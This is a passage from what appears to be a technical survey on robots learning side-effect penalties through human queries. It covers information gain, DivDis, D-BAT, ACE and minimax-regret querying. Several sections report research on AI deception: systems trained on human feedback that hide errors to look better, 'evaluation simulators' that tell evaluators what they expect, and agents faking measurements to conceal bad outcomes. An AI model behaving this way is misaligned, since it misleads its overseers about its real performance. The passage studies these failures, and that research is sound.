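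The robot learned faster with information gain in all four tasks, whether the simulated users had to pick a trajectory or could also answer "about equal". The users also gave fewer wrong answers, especially to the early questions. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020), a fuller account of the work, adds a version of three tasks in which the robot could construct any pair of trajectories, and reports the same outcome. This is a favourable test, though, because the simulated users chose according to the kind of model the robot assumed.

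They then recruited 15 people for the driving and tossing simulations and 12 for a physical robot arm. Each participant answered 30 questions, 15 from each method in random order, without knowing which method had produced each one. Participants found the information-gain questions easier in all three tasks (p < 0.005). They also reported fewer pairs they couldn't tell apart, although the difference was significant only for driving (p < 0.05) and tossing (p < 0.005). At the end, the driving and tossing participants saw one trajectory based on each method's learned reward and preferred the information-gain one (p < 0.05). The researchers skipped this comparison for the arm because it took too much computation.

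The study is good evidence that modelling people's uncertainty produces better questions than volume removal does. It is weaker evidence of how many questions the method saves, because participants answered the same number from each method and none chosen at random. The learned rewards were also general preferences, such as how close to drive to other cars, so applying the result to side-effect penalties is an inference. However, a person comparing two outcomes of a household task would face much the same difficulty.

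The researchers also proposed a rule for when to stop. It expresses each question's burden on the householder in bits, and the robot stops when no question's expected information gain exceeds its burden. If each question's burden were 0.1 bits, the robot would stop once it had two agreeing answers about the jug and two about the bowl, since another answer would be expected to yield only 0.030 bits.

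They prove that this rule is optimal, but the proof treats the remaining questions as a fixed list. A robot that decides as it goes can sometimes do better. Suppose one hypothesis has a probability of 94% and two others have 3% each, answers are reliable, and the robot subtracts 0.33 bits for each question it asks. Asking whether the first hypothesis is true yields an expected 0.327 bits, so a robot following the rule would stop. But in the 6% of cases where the answer is no, one more question would yield a full bit, which makes the first question worth asking.

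The theory of choosing one question at a time has a similar gap. The 2019 paper offered a guarantee that this greedy method comes close to the best sequence of questions. The 2020 paper says that information gain has no such guarantee, because it lacks adaptive submodularity, which Golovin and Krause's proof requires.

### When the person makes the same mistake every time

Random errors average out as the robot asks more questions, but systematic errors don't. Suppose the robot pushes a heavy bookcase across a rug and sometimes cracks the tiles underneath. The robot can feel the tiles give way, but the householder sees an intact rug and says the move was fine.

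Two penalty hypotheses are now available: "penalise what is harmful" and "penalise what looks harmful to the householder". Moving the bookcase is a disagreement state, since only the first hypothesis penalises the hidden cracks. But if the householder always judges by what she can see, both hypotheses predict the same answer. For any answer *y*,

P(harmful | *y*) / P(looks harmful | *y*) = P(harmful) / P(looks harmful).

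The ratio never changes, so every question has zero expected information gain about which of the two hypotheses is correct. A state where the hypotheses disagree is therefore useful only if they also predict different answers from the person.

A robot that mistakes her blindness for random error does worse. If it expects her to object to hidden cracks 90% of the time, each "fine" favours "looks harmful" by nine to one. After two such answers, a robot that started undecided is 98.8% sure of the wrong hypothesis, and a third would make it surer.

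Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied this problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where an AI system learns from people's comparisons of its behaviour. In their example, an assistant installing software hides an error message, and a person who sees no error rates the result more highly. They prove that if people see only part of what happens, and the learning method ignores this, the system learns to maximise how good its behaviour looks to them. When such a system falls short of the best behaviour, it makes its results look better than they are, sacrifices some real performance to make a good impression, or both.

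They also asked what happens if the system knows exactly what people believe about the parts they can't see. Suppose the householder thinks there is a 1% chance of cracked tiles whenever the rug looks intact. A penalty of 10 for cracks and 0 otherwise then has an expected value of 0.1, the same as a penalty of 0.1 whether or not the tiles crack, so her answers about quiet moves can't distinguish the two. But if she hears a crunch and thinks cracks are 50% likely, the expected penalties are 5 and 0.1, and a question about that move would help distinguish them.

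Lang and colleagues prove that, in general, feedback determines the total reward of each sequence of events except for a constant and a set of possible differences that they call the *ambiguity*. The ambiguity sometimes disappears, but it can also be large enough to permit arbitrarily bad behaviour. If the householder never suspects cracks, we cannot learn from her answers how much she would mind them.

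### The theorem on eliciting latent knowledge

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about training AI systems to answer questions honestly in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In their model, a system earns a reward of 1 if its answer matches the best guess of an evaluator who can't observe some of the facts, and 0 otherwise. An *honest* system gives the answer it considers most likely to be true, while an *evaluation simulator* gives the answer the evaluator would consider most likely. The two correspond roughly to the robot's "harmful" and "looks harmful to the householder".

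If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, then every system that performs optimally is an evaluation simulator. This is because when the system's best guess about the truth differs from its best guess about the evaluator's opinion, only the second earns the reward. The householder who always approves of the bookcase is an example of such an evaluator.

Their main theorem shows that training may produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system even when the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, if the evaluator would make some in other situations. The proof compares a reward for telling the truth with a reward for agreeing with the evaluator. The two rewards favor the same answers throughout training and differ only in those other situations, so a system that pursues the second reward still gets a perfect score in training.

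The main theorem assumes that the training process does not favor any one of the systems that perform optimally in training over the others. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the evaluator reasons correctly from what it can see, and that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Their result about predictable mistakes also requires that the best answer depends on circumstances and that answering doesn't change the facts that determine the reward.

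Feedback on behaviour therefore can't guarantee honesty under these conditions, but the theorem doesn't establish how often training would go wrong. A robot that queries a person can also keep both hypotheses open and leave the bookcase alone, an option the theorem doesn't cover. It would then refuse some moves that wouldn't crack anything.

To break the tie, the robot needs evidence on which the two hypotheses predict different answers. It could lift the rug, show the householder the cracked tiles and ask whether she minds. Better instruments can also make a hidden fact visible. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in 1846. But they doubt that developers will ever be able to observe every fact of interest. Lifting the rug would still leave a third hypothesis,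 "looks harmful after an inspection", which differs from "harmful" only where inspections miss something.

They also suggest that future work use feedback from interpretability methods, which examine a system's internal workings instead of its answers. This feedback might show whether the system represents damage separately from what people notice, but they don't test the idea.

### The cost of computing the gain

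The calculation is easy for the tidying robot. Scoring 1,000 events with two possible answers each would take 2,000 updates with the original formula. Houlsby and colleagues' version requires only the current probabilities and each rule's prediction for each event.

Choosing a question takes longer when the hypotheses are continuous reward weights and the questions are pairs of trajectories. The robot then has to work with a sample of hypotheses. With 100 sampled hypotheses, 500,000 candidate pairs and two answers, choosing one question takes 100 million evaluations of the choice model. Creating the trajectories takes further computation, so Bıyık and colleagues calculated the trajectories' features in advance. In another of their studies, which used volume removal, participants waited about 45 seconds for each question, and several complained. Information gain takes about as much computation,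 so it wouldn't shorten the wait.

Neural networks also have to be retrained after every label, as *BatchBALD* (2019) points out, so many applications request labels for several top-scoring cases at once and add up their scores. The sum can count the same information more than once. For example, the scores of two questions about the jug add up to 1.06 bits, but together the questions yield only 0.742 bits.

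### A wrong prior or error model

Every score above depends on probabilities that the designer must supply. Suppose the designer sets the error rate at 10%, but the householder actually errs 30% of the time. After two agreeing answers about the jug, the robot is 98.8% confident when it should be 84% confident. If the designer instead assumes 30% when the true rate is 10%, one answer must lead the other by six, rather than two, before the robot reaches the same confidence. Overestimating the error rate therefore makes the robot ask more questions, while underestimating it leaves the robot too sure of a wrong rule. *Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (2022) likewise found that models that assume noisier answers suffer less from the bias that a wrong model introduces.

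The robot can also estimate the error rate as it asks questions. All four rules predict an objection to moving the guest's vase, so asking about it doesn't help the robot choose between them, but the householder's answers to such questions show how often she slips. Statisticians call the error rate a *nuisance parameter* because it affects the answers but isn't what the learner wants to know. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (2023) shows that a more accurate prior for such parameters can reduce bias, and treats learning about them as a secondary goal.

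A wrong prior over the rules can stop the robot from asking any questions. Suppose earlier training has left the robot 97% sure of the blue rule, with 1% for each of the others. The best available question, about a blue plastic bucket, has an expected gain of only 0.072 bits. If the robot asks only when the expected gain exceeds 0.1 bits, it asks nothing, even if the householder cares about fragility. If a rule starts with a probability of zero, no number of answers can raise that probability.

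The problem is harder when the list of candidate rules doesn't contain the true one. Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025) point out in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* that a wrong model then harms both the choice of questions and the interpretation of answers. Expected information gain doesn't account for whether the questions resemble the cases the learner will face later. It also doesn't account for whether the learner's estimation errors add to the model's built-in error or partly cancel it.

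They proposed a score that multiplies the gain by a factor for each of these. In three simulated tasks (fitting a line to a curve, locating the source of a signal and predicting drug levels in the blood), their score led to more accurate predictions than information gain alone. In the last two tasks, its questions were less representative than any other method's, so the improvement can't have come just from asking about typical cases. None of the tasks involved human judgements, and the method adds settings that the researchers don't yet know how to choose automatically.

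A missing rule can still cause problems for the tidying robot when it treats answers as fallible. Suppose again that the householder objects only to moving the guest's fragile things. The robot asks about the tumbler, the blue bucket, the grey box on the high shelf and the guest's suitcase, and she truthfully says that all of them are fine to move. Each of the four rules has now made one wrong prediction, so the rules are again equally likely. The robot could repeat these questions indefinitely, blaming the contradictions on her mistakes. But each rule mispredicts 25% of her answers, when the designer expected 10%, and after enough questions that mismatch is a good reason to look for a rule that isn't on the list.

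## Image and text experiments: training hypotheses to disagree, then labelling a few cases

The calculations so far began with a list of rules, but a robot that learns from camera images has only a neural network that turns an image into a verdict. It is hard to tell from the network's weights which feature the verdict depends on. To find disagreement states, the robot first needs several networks, or several parts of one, that fit the householder's verdicts by relying on different features. Researchers have mostly studied this problem with image and text classifiers. None of the experiments below involves side effects, so applying their results to penalties is an inference.

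### Why copies of a network make a poor committee

Training the same network several times from different random starting weights gives a committee called an *ensemble*, but its members tend to learn the same thing. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce errors on the labelled data, and it has a *simplicity bias*, which means it learns simple features first. Once a simple feature accounts for every label, there is hardly any error left to push the network towards another. Changing the starting weights does not remove this bias.

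The bias can be extreme. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) trained a network on handwritten digits in which each digit always had its own colour. When they tested it on digits in random colours, it got 12.3% right, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. They also joined images of a handwritten 0 or 1 to images of cars and trucks, so that the digit and the vehicle predicted the label equally well. When only the vehicle determined the label, the network scored 50.0%, the same as chance.

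Lee and colleagues compared whole ensembles on an artificial task with three equally useful inputs. Networks trained independently all relied on roughly the same mix of the three. Networks trained to disagree each came much closer to relying on a single input.

If all of the tidying robot's copies learn blueness, they will agree that it may move the householder's clear glass jug. The robot will then calculate an expected information gain of about zero for asking whether it may move the jug, which is the question it most needs to ask. A single network's uncertainty is no better a guide. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with a toy task. When a model has learned a spurious feature, its uncertainty estimates also depend on that feature, so it can be highly confident about points it gets wrong.

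### How DivDis trains its heads

Lee and colleagues' method, DivDis, has two stages, diversifying and disambiguating. It needs labelled *source* data, such as the householder's past verdicts, and unlabelled *target* data, such as the candidate pool. In their example, every labelled cow stands on grass and every labelled camel on sand. One classifier could use the animal and another the background, and a single labelled picture of a cow in the desert would show which classifier is right.

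DivDis uses one network with several *heads*. The shared part of the network turns an image into a list of numbers, and each head is a small final layer that turns those numbers into a prediction. Training lowers the sum

Σ CE(*i*) + λ₁ Σ MI(*i*, *j*) + λ₂ Σ REG(*i*),

where *i* and *j* are heads, the middle sum runs over pairs of different heads, and the designer sets the weights λ₁ and λ₂.

CE is the *cross-entropy*, which measures how badly a head fits the labelled data. For each example it equals −ln(p), where p is the probability the head gave to the correct label. An example adds 0.105 if p is 90% and 2.30 if p is 10%. This term keeps every head consistent with the labels the householder has already given.

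MI is the *mutual information* between two heads' predictions on the unlabelled data, or how much one head's prediction reveals about the other's:

MI(*i*, *j*) = Σ P(*a*, *b*) log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) P(*b*))],

where *a* and *b* run over the possible predictions of the two heads. Lowering it pushes the heads apart on the pool, where no labels hold them together.

REG, an optional regulariser, compares how often a head predicts each label across the pool with the proportions the designer expects, such as those in the labelled data. Without it, a head could fit the labels and then answer "allow" for everything in the pool. The middle term would not discourage this, because a constant answer has zero mutual information with any other head's answers.

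Because the heads share most of the network, adding more of them takes little extra time or memory. Each training step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary one, mainly because the network processes a batch of unlabelled images as well as a labelled batch.

### Why independence and not opposition

Lee and colleagues train the heads to be statistically independent rather than to disagree as much as possible. Their reason is that two heads can disagree completely while both use only colour. This would happen if one head followed the blue rule and another gave the opposite answer for every object in the pool.

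A pool might contain equal numbers of objects that are blue and fragile, only blue, only fragile, and neither. If one head follows the blue rule and the other the fragile rule, each combination of verdicts occurs a quarter of the time. Knowing one verdict then reveals nothing about the other, so their mutual information is zero. If both heads follow the blue rule, the mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum for two possible verdicts. It is also 1 bit if one head follows the blue rule and the other always contradicts it, so DivDis discourages perfect opposition as strongly as perfect agreement.

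Two independent heads still disagree on about half of this pool. That is convenient for asking questions, but it also builds in an assumption about how often the true rule and its rival disagree.

### Choosing a head with a few labels

After training, DivDis scores each unlabelled case by how much the heads disagree on it, Σ|*fᵢ*(*x*) − *fⱼ*(*x*)|, where *fᵢ*(*x*) is head *i*'s prediction for case *x* and the sum runs over all pairs of heads. It selects the *m* highest-scoring cases for labelling and keeps the head that is most accurate on them. Lee and colleagues used two heads and 16 labels in most experiments.

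With two heads, one correct label on a clear disagreement is enough, and further labels only protect against mistakes.

With four heads, picking all *m* cases at once can waste questions. Suppose the heads have learned the robot's four rules exactly, and the 40 mixed events consist of 20 like the jug and 20 like the blue glass bowl. All 40 split the heads two against two, so they get the same score. If the robot picks two at random, there is a 49% chance that both are the same kind, in which case the second answer doesn't separate the heads any further. Real heads give probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers, which could make this worse. If they are slightly more confident about the jugs, all 20 jugs will rank above the first bowl, and 16 labels will leave the fragile and high-shelf rules tied.

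The robot can avoid this by asking one question at a time, as in greedy splitting, which requires no retraining. But Lee and colleagues didn't test it, and with two heads it would have made little difference.

They also describe a way to choose a head without any target labels, using heat maps of the parts of an image that most affect each head's prediction. On the joined digit-and-vehicle images, one head's map highlighted the digit and the other's the vehicle, so a person who knew which mattered could choose the right head after seeing the maps for a single image. A householder could likewise judge a head whose map highlighted a vase's blue glaze, but a map couldn't highlight a guest's ownership of the vase, because no part of the image shows it.

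### Tests with a perfectly misleading feature

In the tests most like the robot's problem, the spurious feature predicts every label. Waterbirds, a standard benchmark, contains pictures of waterbirds and landbirds pasted onto backgrounds of water or land. To make a version called Waterbirds-CC ("complete correlation"), Lee and colleagues removed every labelled picture in which the bird and the background didn't match. The unlabelled pictures still included mismatches.

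They reported *worst-group accuracy*, a classifier's accuracy on the combination of bird and background it gets wrong most often. A classifier that looks only at the background can get every picture right where the bird and background match and still score zero.

The text experiment used a modified version of MultiNLI, a dataset for training classifiers to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Words such as "never" and "nobody" often accompany contradictions, and in the modified data they always did.

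| Method | Waterbirds-CC, worst group | MultiNLI-CC, worst group |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| Ordinary training | 7.0% | 22.8% |
| JTT | 26.5% | 40.5% |
| Group DRO | 47.1% | 39.8% |
| DivDis | 82.4% | 71.5% |

JTT and Group DRO are designed to reduce reliance on spurious features by giving more weight to the groups or examples that a classifier gets wrong. They therefore need at least a few labelled exceptions. These datasets contained none, and Lee and colleagues expected both methods to fail. An ordinary ensemble of two networks, using the same selection step as DivDis, is a more informative comparison. Well-chosen queries can't help much if every network in an ensemble has learned to rely on the background, and this ensemble reached only 36.0% on Waterbirds-CC, hardly better than its 34.8% without the selection step.

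They then varied the number of target labels from 4 to 128. DivDis with 4 labels did better than two other methods with 128. One added the labelled target examples to ordinary training, and the other trained a network normally and then refitted its last layer on them. DivDis uses the labels only to choose between two finished classifiers, which is easier than learning a new rule from them, as the other methods must. It also trained on unlabelled target images, which the other methods did not have. The 32-fold reduction in labels therefore reflects the whole procedure, and most of it may come from the training stage.

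Both selection methods were tested with the same heads on the joined digit-and-vehicle images (MNIST-CIFAR), so the comparison shows how many fewer labels are needed when the questions are chosen. One chosen label was enough to find the better head, while random selection needed about 32. Half of the unlabelled images were mismatched, so with perfect heads, five random labels would have included at least one disagreement 97% of the time. The heads made many mistakes, which probably explains why random selection needed more than that.

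Disagreement is much rarer in the robot's pool, where random labelling would take 74 questions to have a 95% chance of finding even one case. Choosing which cases to label could therefore save more questions there, provided that training produced the right heads.

### Harder cases for DivDis

DivDis did much worse on the standard version of CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. The task is to recognise hair colour, and gender is the spurious feature. The labelled data here includes some exceptions to the correlation between gender and hair colour, which the older methods can learn from. DivDis reached a worst-group accuracy of 55.0%, compared with 81.1% for JTT.

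JTT scored higher only when the researchers chose its settings using labels for the spurious feature. When they used average accuracy instead, JTT fell to 40.6% and DivDis stayed at 55.0%. Labelling the spurious feature would mean asking a householder many more questions, because they would have to say which objects were blue as well as which ones mattered. Still, 55.0% is a poor result. If the robot's record already contains a few mixed objects, giving those more weight may work better than training heads to disagree.

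The gain was also small on the chest X-rays in which drains accompany collapsed lungs. For patients without a drain, DivDis raised the area under the curve from 0.717 to 0.737. This measure is the probability that a classifier ranks a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it, so random guessing would score 0.5. The researchers also made sure that half of the unlabelled X-rays showed a drain, which they could do only because they already knew that drains were the spurious feature.

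The test that most closely matches the robot's four rules used collages of four small images, each of which predicted the label perfectly in the labelled data. Lee and colleagues trained two or four heads and checked how well the best head had learned each image's feature.

| Heads | Handwritten digits | House numbers | Clothing | Vehicles and animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 98.1% | 66.5% | 62.5% | 51.5% |
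| Four | 99.4% | 75.1% | 66.1% | 53.4% |
| Trained with the right labels | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Four heads did better than two, but they barely learned the hardest feature. If the householder cared about the equivalent of that feature, no number of questions would find a good head, because the committee wouldn't contain one. The pictures were only eight pixels by eight, and even training with the right labels didn't do very well on the hardest of them.

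### The bound for random labels

Lee and colleagues also proved a limit on the number of random labels needed to choose the best of *N* heads with a probability of at least 1 − δ:

*m* = 2(ln 2*N* − ln δ) / Δ²,

where Δ is the difference in error rate between the best head and the next best. Suppose the robot has two heads, one always right and the other wrong on the 4% of events that are mixed. With *N* = 2, Δ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 5,480 labels. That is more than five times the size of the pool.

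The bound is so loose because its proof relies on estimating each head's error rate separately to within Δ/2, or two percentage points. But the two heads make the same predictions on 96% of events, where any mistakes cancel out of the comparison, so only their disagreements matter. If one head is always right, labelling a single disagreement is enough to identify it, so the number of labels needed grows as 1/Δ instead of 1/Δ².

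The proof also has to cover much harder cases. Two heads could disagree about every event, with one right 52% of the time and the other 48%. Their accuracies again differ by 0.04, but each label is now weak evidence, and picking the better head 95% of the time would take about 1,700 random labels. The bound is three times too high even for this case. It also doesn't apply to labels that the robot requests because the heads disagree, so it can't explain why one label was enough on MNIST-CIFAR.

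### Training for opposition after all

D-BAT, the method that Pagliardini and colleagues developed at about the same time, does train for opposition. Their argument concerns the worst case. The true rule fits the labelled data, so a first classifier can't be more wrong on new cases than the amount by which it differs from the most different rule that also fits the labels. They therefore train one network normally, and then train a second to fit the same labels while disagreeing with the first on unlabelled data. For each unlabelled case, the second network pays

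−ln[P₁(0) P₂(1) + P₁(1) P₂(0)],

where P₁ and P₂ are the two networks' probabilities for labels 0 and 1. The expression in brackets is the probability that the networks would disagree if each drew a label at random. If both give the same label a probability of 99%, the cost is 3.92. If each gives 99% to a different label, it is 0.02.

This works when the unlabelled cases all fall outside the training pattern. Pagliardini and colleagues prove that, under this condition, if two features predict the label equally well and the first network uses only one of them, the second network will use the other. For the robot, the unlabelled pool might hold clear glass and blue plastic but no blue glass or grey plastic. "Fragile" is then the rule that contradicts "blue" on every object in the pool.

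D-BAT raised accuracy on the coloured digits from 12.3% to 90.2%, and on the digit-and-vehicle images from 50.0% to 73.3%. When the researchers replaced the unlabelled vehicle images with pictures of frogs, cats and other things, accuracy on the vehicles reached only 58.0%. These figures are for the better of the two networks, which the researchers picked using labelled validation data, so the figures don't measure how many questions it takes to pick one.

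The unlabelled pool can also introduce a new shortcut. If the network can distinguish unlabelled cases from labelled ones more easily than it can learn a second feature, it can reverse its predictions on the unlabelled cases. Suppose the householder's record came from the robot's old camera and the pool from a new one with a yellowish tint. A network could follow the blue rule on ordinary images and the opposite rule on yellowish ones. It would then disagree with a network that always follows the blue rule on every image in the pool, without having learned anything about fragility.

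### The spurious ratio

The two methods make opposite assumptions about the pool. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) examined the consequences in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*. They defined the *spurious ratio* as the share of cases on which the spurious rule and the true rule agree. The ratio is 1 if the rules always agree, 0 if they never do, and 0.5 if they agree only by chance, as in a balanced pool.

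The first experiment uses points in a square. The true rule separates left from right and the spurious rule separates top from bottom, but the labelled points fill only two opposite corners, where the rules agree. The first classifier learns the spurious rule. If the unlabelled points come only from the other two corners (a ratio of 0), D-BAT's second classifier learns the true rule, while a version of DivDis that trains its classifiers in sequence learns a diagonal line halfway between the two rules. If the unlabelled points come from all four corners (a ratio of 0.5), DivDis learns the true rule, while D-BAT learns the exact reverse of the spurious rule, which contradicts the labels.

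The same pattern appeared with neural networks on MNIST-CIFAR. D-BAT did best at a ratio of 0 and DivDis at 0.5. At other ratios, accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points, and changing the weight on disagreement didn't recover the lost accuracy. As the ratio approached 1, the accuracy of both methods fell to chance.

The 30-point drop was an extreme case from an artificial dataset. The effect was much smaller on a version of CelebA, a set of real photographs, in which gender predicted every labelled hair colour. D-BAT's average accuracy was 84.6% at a ratio of 0 and 82.8% at 0.5, while the sequential version of DivDis scored 84.8% and 86.1%. Both methods lost more than eight points when the ratio reached 1 and the pool had no mismatches.

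This is a problem for the robot, because its pool has a ratio of 0.96 or more for any two of its rules. Suppose half of the 960 ordinary events involve objects with all four features and half involve objects with none. The blue and high-shelf rules then disagree only on the 40 mixed events, 20 each way, and their mutual information is 0.76 bits of a possible 1. DivDis would treat two correctly learned rules as nearly identical. It could lower the mutual information by making one head give odd verdicts on ordinary objects, and only the labelled data would limit this.

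### The starting network and the number of heads

Benoit and colleagues found that the choice of network also mattered a lot. They tried ten combinations of design and *pretraining*, the general training a network receives before it learns a particular task. On Waterbirds-CC, DivDis reached 70.5% with its best network and 49.4% with the next best, while D-BAT reached 67.7% with its best and 57.2% with the next best. When DivDis used the same design as its best network but without pretraining, it reached 25.0%. Across both datasets in this test, the second-best network typically scored 10 to 20 points lower than the best.

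No network was best on both datasets. Performance on ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled photographs, was also a poor guide, since the network with the highest score there did badly at both tasks. In another experiment, the researchers changed only the unlabelled data. With one pool, D-BAT scored 89.2% with a simple network and 56.7% with a more elaborate one. With another pool, it scored 55.4% with the simple network and 77.0% with the elaborate one. The better network depended on the unlabelled pool, so a designer has to consider the two together.

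These figures are for the best head, so they leave out any mistakes in choosing it at the questioning stage. The best DivDis result is 12 points below the 82.4% that Lee and colleagues reported for the same task. The gap may be because Benoit and colleagues used a different build of the dataset and switched off the random alterations that DivDis normally applies to training images.

More heads didn't make up for a worse network. Going from two heads to five left DivDis between 48% and 52% accuracy on Waterbirds-CC with its second-best network, and D-BAT's best result stayed at 57.1%. Accuracy fell when DivDis used many more heads, up to 64. The paper's preliminary explanation is that averaging over so many pairs of heads makes the disagreement term hard to optimise. Two extra heads did help on the collages, but those had four known features for the heads to learn, while Waterbirds-CC has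 one main rival to the true feature.

### Many diverse heads that are all wrong

There is a deeper reason adding heads may not help. Benoit and colleagues prove that, for some numbers *n* of unlabelled cases, one can construct 2*n* − 1 hypotheses that all do no better than chance, even though any two agree on at most half of the cases.

Suppose, for example, that the robot is considering four unfamiliar objects, and the householder wouldn't mind it moving any of them. Six hypotheses each penalise moving a different pair of objects, and a seventh penalises moving all four. Any two of the seven agree on two objects or on none, so the committee is as diverse as DivDis or D-BAT could require. Yet the first six are each right about only two of the objects, and the seventh is wrong about all of them. If the householder did mind some of the moves, reversing every hypothesis's prediction for those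 objects would give seven equally diverse and equally inaccurate hypotheses. For larger numbers of cases, the proof uses an error-correcting code with the same property.

All seven could fit the householder's past verdicts perfectly, since a flexible network can combine any verdicts on old objects with any verdicts on new ones. The proposition is only that disagreement alone can't rule out such a committee, not that training will produce one. Something else has to favour sensible rules, in practice the network's design and pretraining. Benoit and colleagues came close to the bad case when they trained networks from scratch on an image task with a planted spurious feature. The best heads scored between 57% and 60%, where guessing would give 50%. Their predictions followed the wrong patterns, but other networks could learn those patterns roughly as consistently as the true labels, so the predictions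 weren't random.

DivDis has no built-in warning that both heads are worthless, because it always returns whichever head scores highest. With two heads and two possible verdicts, exactly one head is right about each disagreement, so one of them must score at least 50%. If both are worthless and the householder's answers favour neither, the winner will get on average about 60% of 16 labels right by luck, and 13 or more right only about 2% of the time. A designer could therefore require at least 13 out of 16 before trusting the winner, which is a reason to ask more questions than the bare minimum.

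### Successors since 2024

The main DivDis and D-BAT results date from 2022 and the critique from 2023, and all used networks that are small by 2026 standards. Later work has mostly tried to relax the assumptions about the pool. *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) trains disagreeing networks without a separate unlabelled dataset. That would make training simpler, but the robot would still need a pool to choose its questions from.

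The most direct successor is ACE, from *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025). The designer sets a minimum for the *mix rate*, the share of unlabelled cases on which the rules disagree. With two rules, the mix rate is 1 minus the spurious ratio. ACE picks the cases on which its heads are already most likely to disagree, up to that minimum share, and trains the heads to disagree more confidently only on those cases. The required share rises gradually from zero during training.

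For the robot's pool, the designer could set the minimum at 4%. ACE would then push the heads to disagree on about 40 of the 1,000 events and put no pressure on the rest. If the designer set it at 10% instead, ACE would force the heads to disagree on at least 60 ordinary events.

Daniels and colleagues prove that a set of correct heads gets the lowest possible loss under ACE as long as the assumed minimum isn't above the true rate of disagreement. Under D-BAT this holds only if the rules disagree about everything, and under DivDis only at the one rate where they are statistically independent. In tests on six image and text datasets, ACE did best when the assumed minimum was not above the true rate and fairly close to it. The lowest rate they tried was 10%, so its performance at the robot's 4% is unknown. They suggest estimating the rate by raising the minimum until the loss on held-out data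 climbs, but they set the threshold for this using the right answers.

On the standard Waterbirds data, which includes a few labelled exceptions, ACE's worst-group accuracy was 70.9%, compared with 67.7% for DivDis, a difference within the margin of error. ACE was more clearly ahead in learning the rival feature, the background, which it recognised correctly in 90.7% of pictures, compared with 72.9% for DivDis. This matters for asking questions, because a head that has learned the blue rule inaccurately will create disagreements that have nothing to do with colour.

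One of the experiments resembles the robot's problem of telling "harmful" from "looks harmful". In *measurement tampering detection*, a language model predicts several measurements of an outcome. The measurements are always accurate in the trusted data, but in the untrusted data an AI agent may have faked them to hide a bad result. About 10% of those cases were faked.

ACE trained two heads to agree on the trusted data and to disagree on some of the rest. The researchers knew that a good outcome never came with bad measurements, so when the heads disagreed, the one that predicted a bad outcome had to be tracking the actual outcome. This let them choose a head without asking anyone. ACE trailed the best existing method on both datasets, though it came within one percentage point on one of them and used less information. It did better than DivDis on both. The same method could help the robot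 if the two hypotheses disagreed only when there was hidden damage.

Daniels and colleagues concede that heads can still learn to disagree about something irrelevant. Varied data may reduce that risk. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) studies learners with labelled data from several environments. If the spurious feature behaves the same way in all of them, even unlimited data may not identify the true feature. If it varies enough, learners need less data, and in one setting the amount falls with the square of a measure of that variation. Verdicts from three very different households could therefore be more useful than those from thirty similar ones, although people in different households may also object to different things.

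### Building a pool for a penalty

To use DivDis on the tidying robot, a designer would first have to rebalance the pool. Keeping the 40 mixed events and only 40 of the ordinary ones would lower the spurious ratio for the blue and high-shelf rules to 0.5. But the robot can pick out the mixed events only if it already recognises all four features, and then it could write down the four rules without training heads to discover them.

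Without such a list, it could keep the events that look least like the householder's record. This should catch many unfamiliar mixtures, but also dark photographs and rooms it has never entered, which give a network the sort of shortcut that can make D-BAT fail. A safer option is to create variety on purpose, for instance by photographing the same vase on the floor and on a shelf. None of these experiments tested either approach on a robot's side effects.

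The labels in the experiments were correct answers taken from existing datasets, so nobody had to judge a strange case, and the small number of labels DivDis needed doesn't measure human effort. DivDis also picks a head by the number of labels it gets right, so a mistake about a smashed vase counts the same as a mistake about an unnecessary detour. To weight its mistakes by the harm they would do, a robot would need to know how much the householder minds each one, and a verdict of "penalise" or "allow" doesn't include that information.

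## Planning simulations: asking only about side effects that could change the plan

A robot doesn't always need to know which penalty hypothesis is true. If nothing in the attic affects how it cleans the kitchen, a question about the attic wastes the householder's time, however much the hypotheses disagree about it. Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh wrote two papers on robots that ask only about side effects that could change their plans. Both papers study side effects directly, so we don't have to extrapolate from results on classification. But their results come from small simulated grids where a program answered the questions.

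### Free, locked and unknown features

In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018), the robot knows exactly how its world works and what its actions would change, but not which of those changes the user would mind. A *feature* is a changeable part of the world, such as whether a carpet is clean or where a box stands, not a property like fragility. The robot knows it may change *free* features, such as its own position, and must leave *locked* features alone. The rest are *unknown*.

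The robot treats every unknown feature as locked until the user says otherwise. A *safely-optimal policy* is the best plan that changes no locked or unknown feature. (A policy is a rule for what to do in each state.) The robot finds it by linear programming. It chooses *x*(*s*, *a*), the expected number of times it will take action *a* in state *s*, with later visits counting for less, so as to maximise

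Σ *x*(*s*, *a*) *r*(*s*, *a*),

where *r* is the reward for the task. The solution must obey the rules of the world, and *x*(*s*, *a*) must be 0 in every state where a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value.

Each way of dividing the unknown features into free and locked ones is a penalty hypothesis. Finding the true hypothesis takes one question per unknown feature, as it did with the tidying robot's 14 open combinations.

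This caution may force the robot to take long detours or leave it with no plan at all, so it asks questions to get permission for a better plan.

### Unknowns that never deserve a question

In the 2018 paper's main example, a user asks the robot to turn off a switch across a building. The shortest route would dirty a carpet. The robot could instead go through door 1, which is open, and leave the next room through door 2, which is closed. Boxes 1 and 2 stand in the way, so it must either move one of them or take a longer path around both. There is also a third box and a third door. The robot doesn't know whether it may dirty the carpet, move any of the boxes, or open or close any of the doors.

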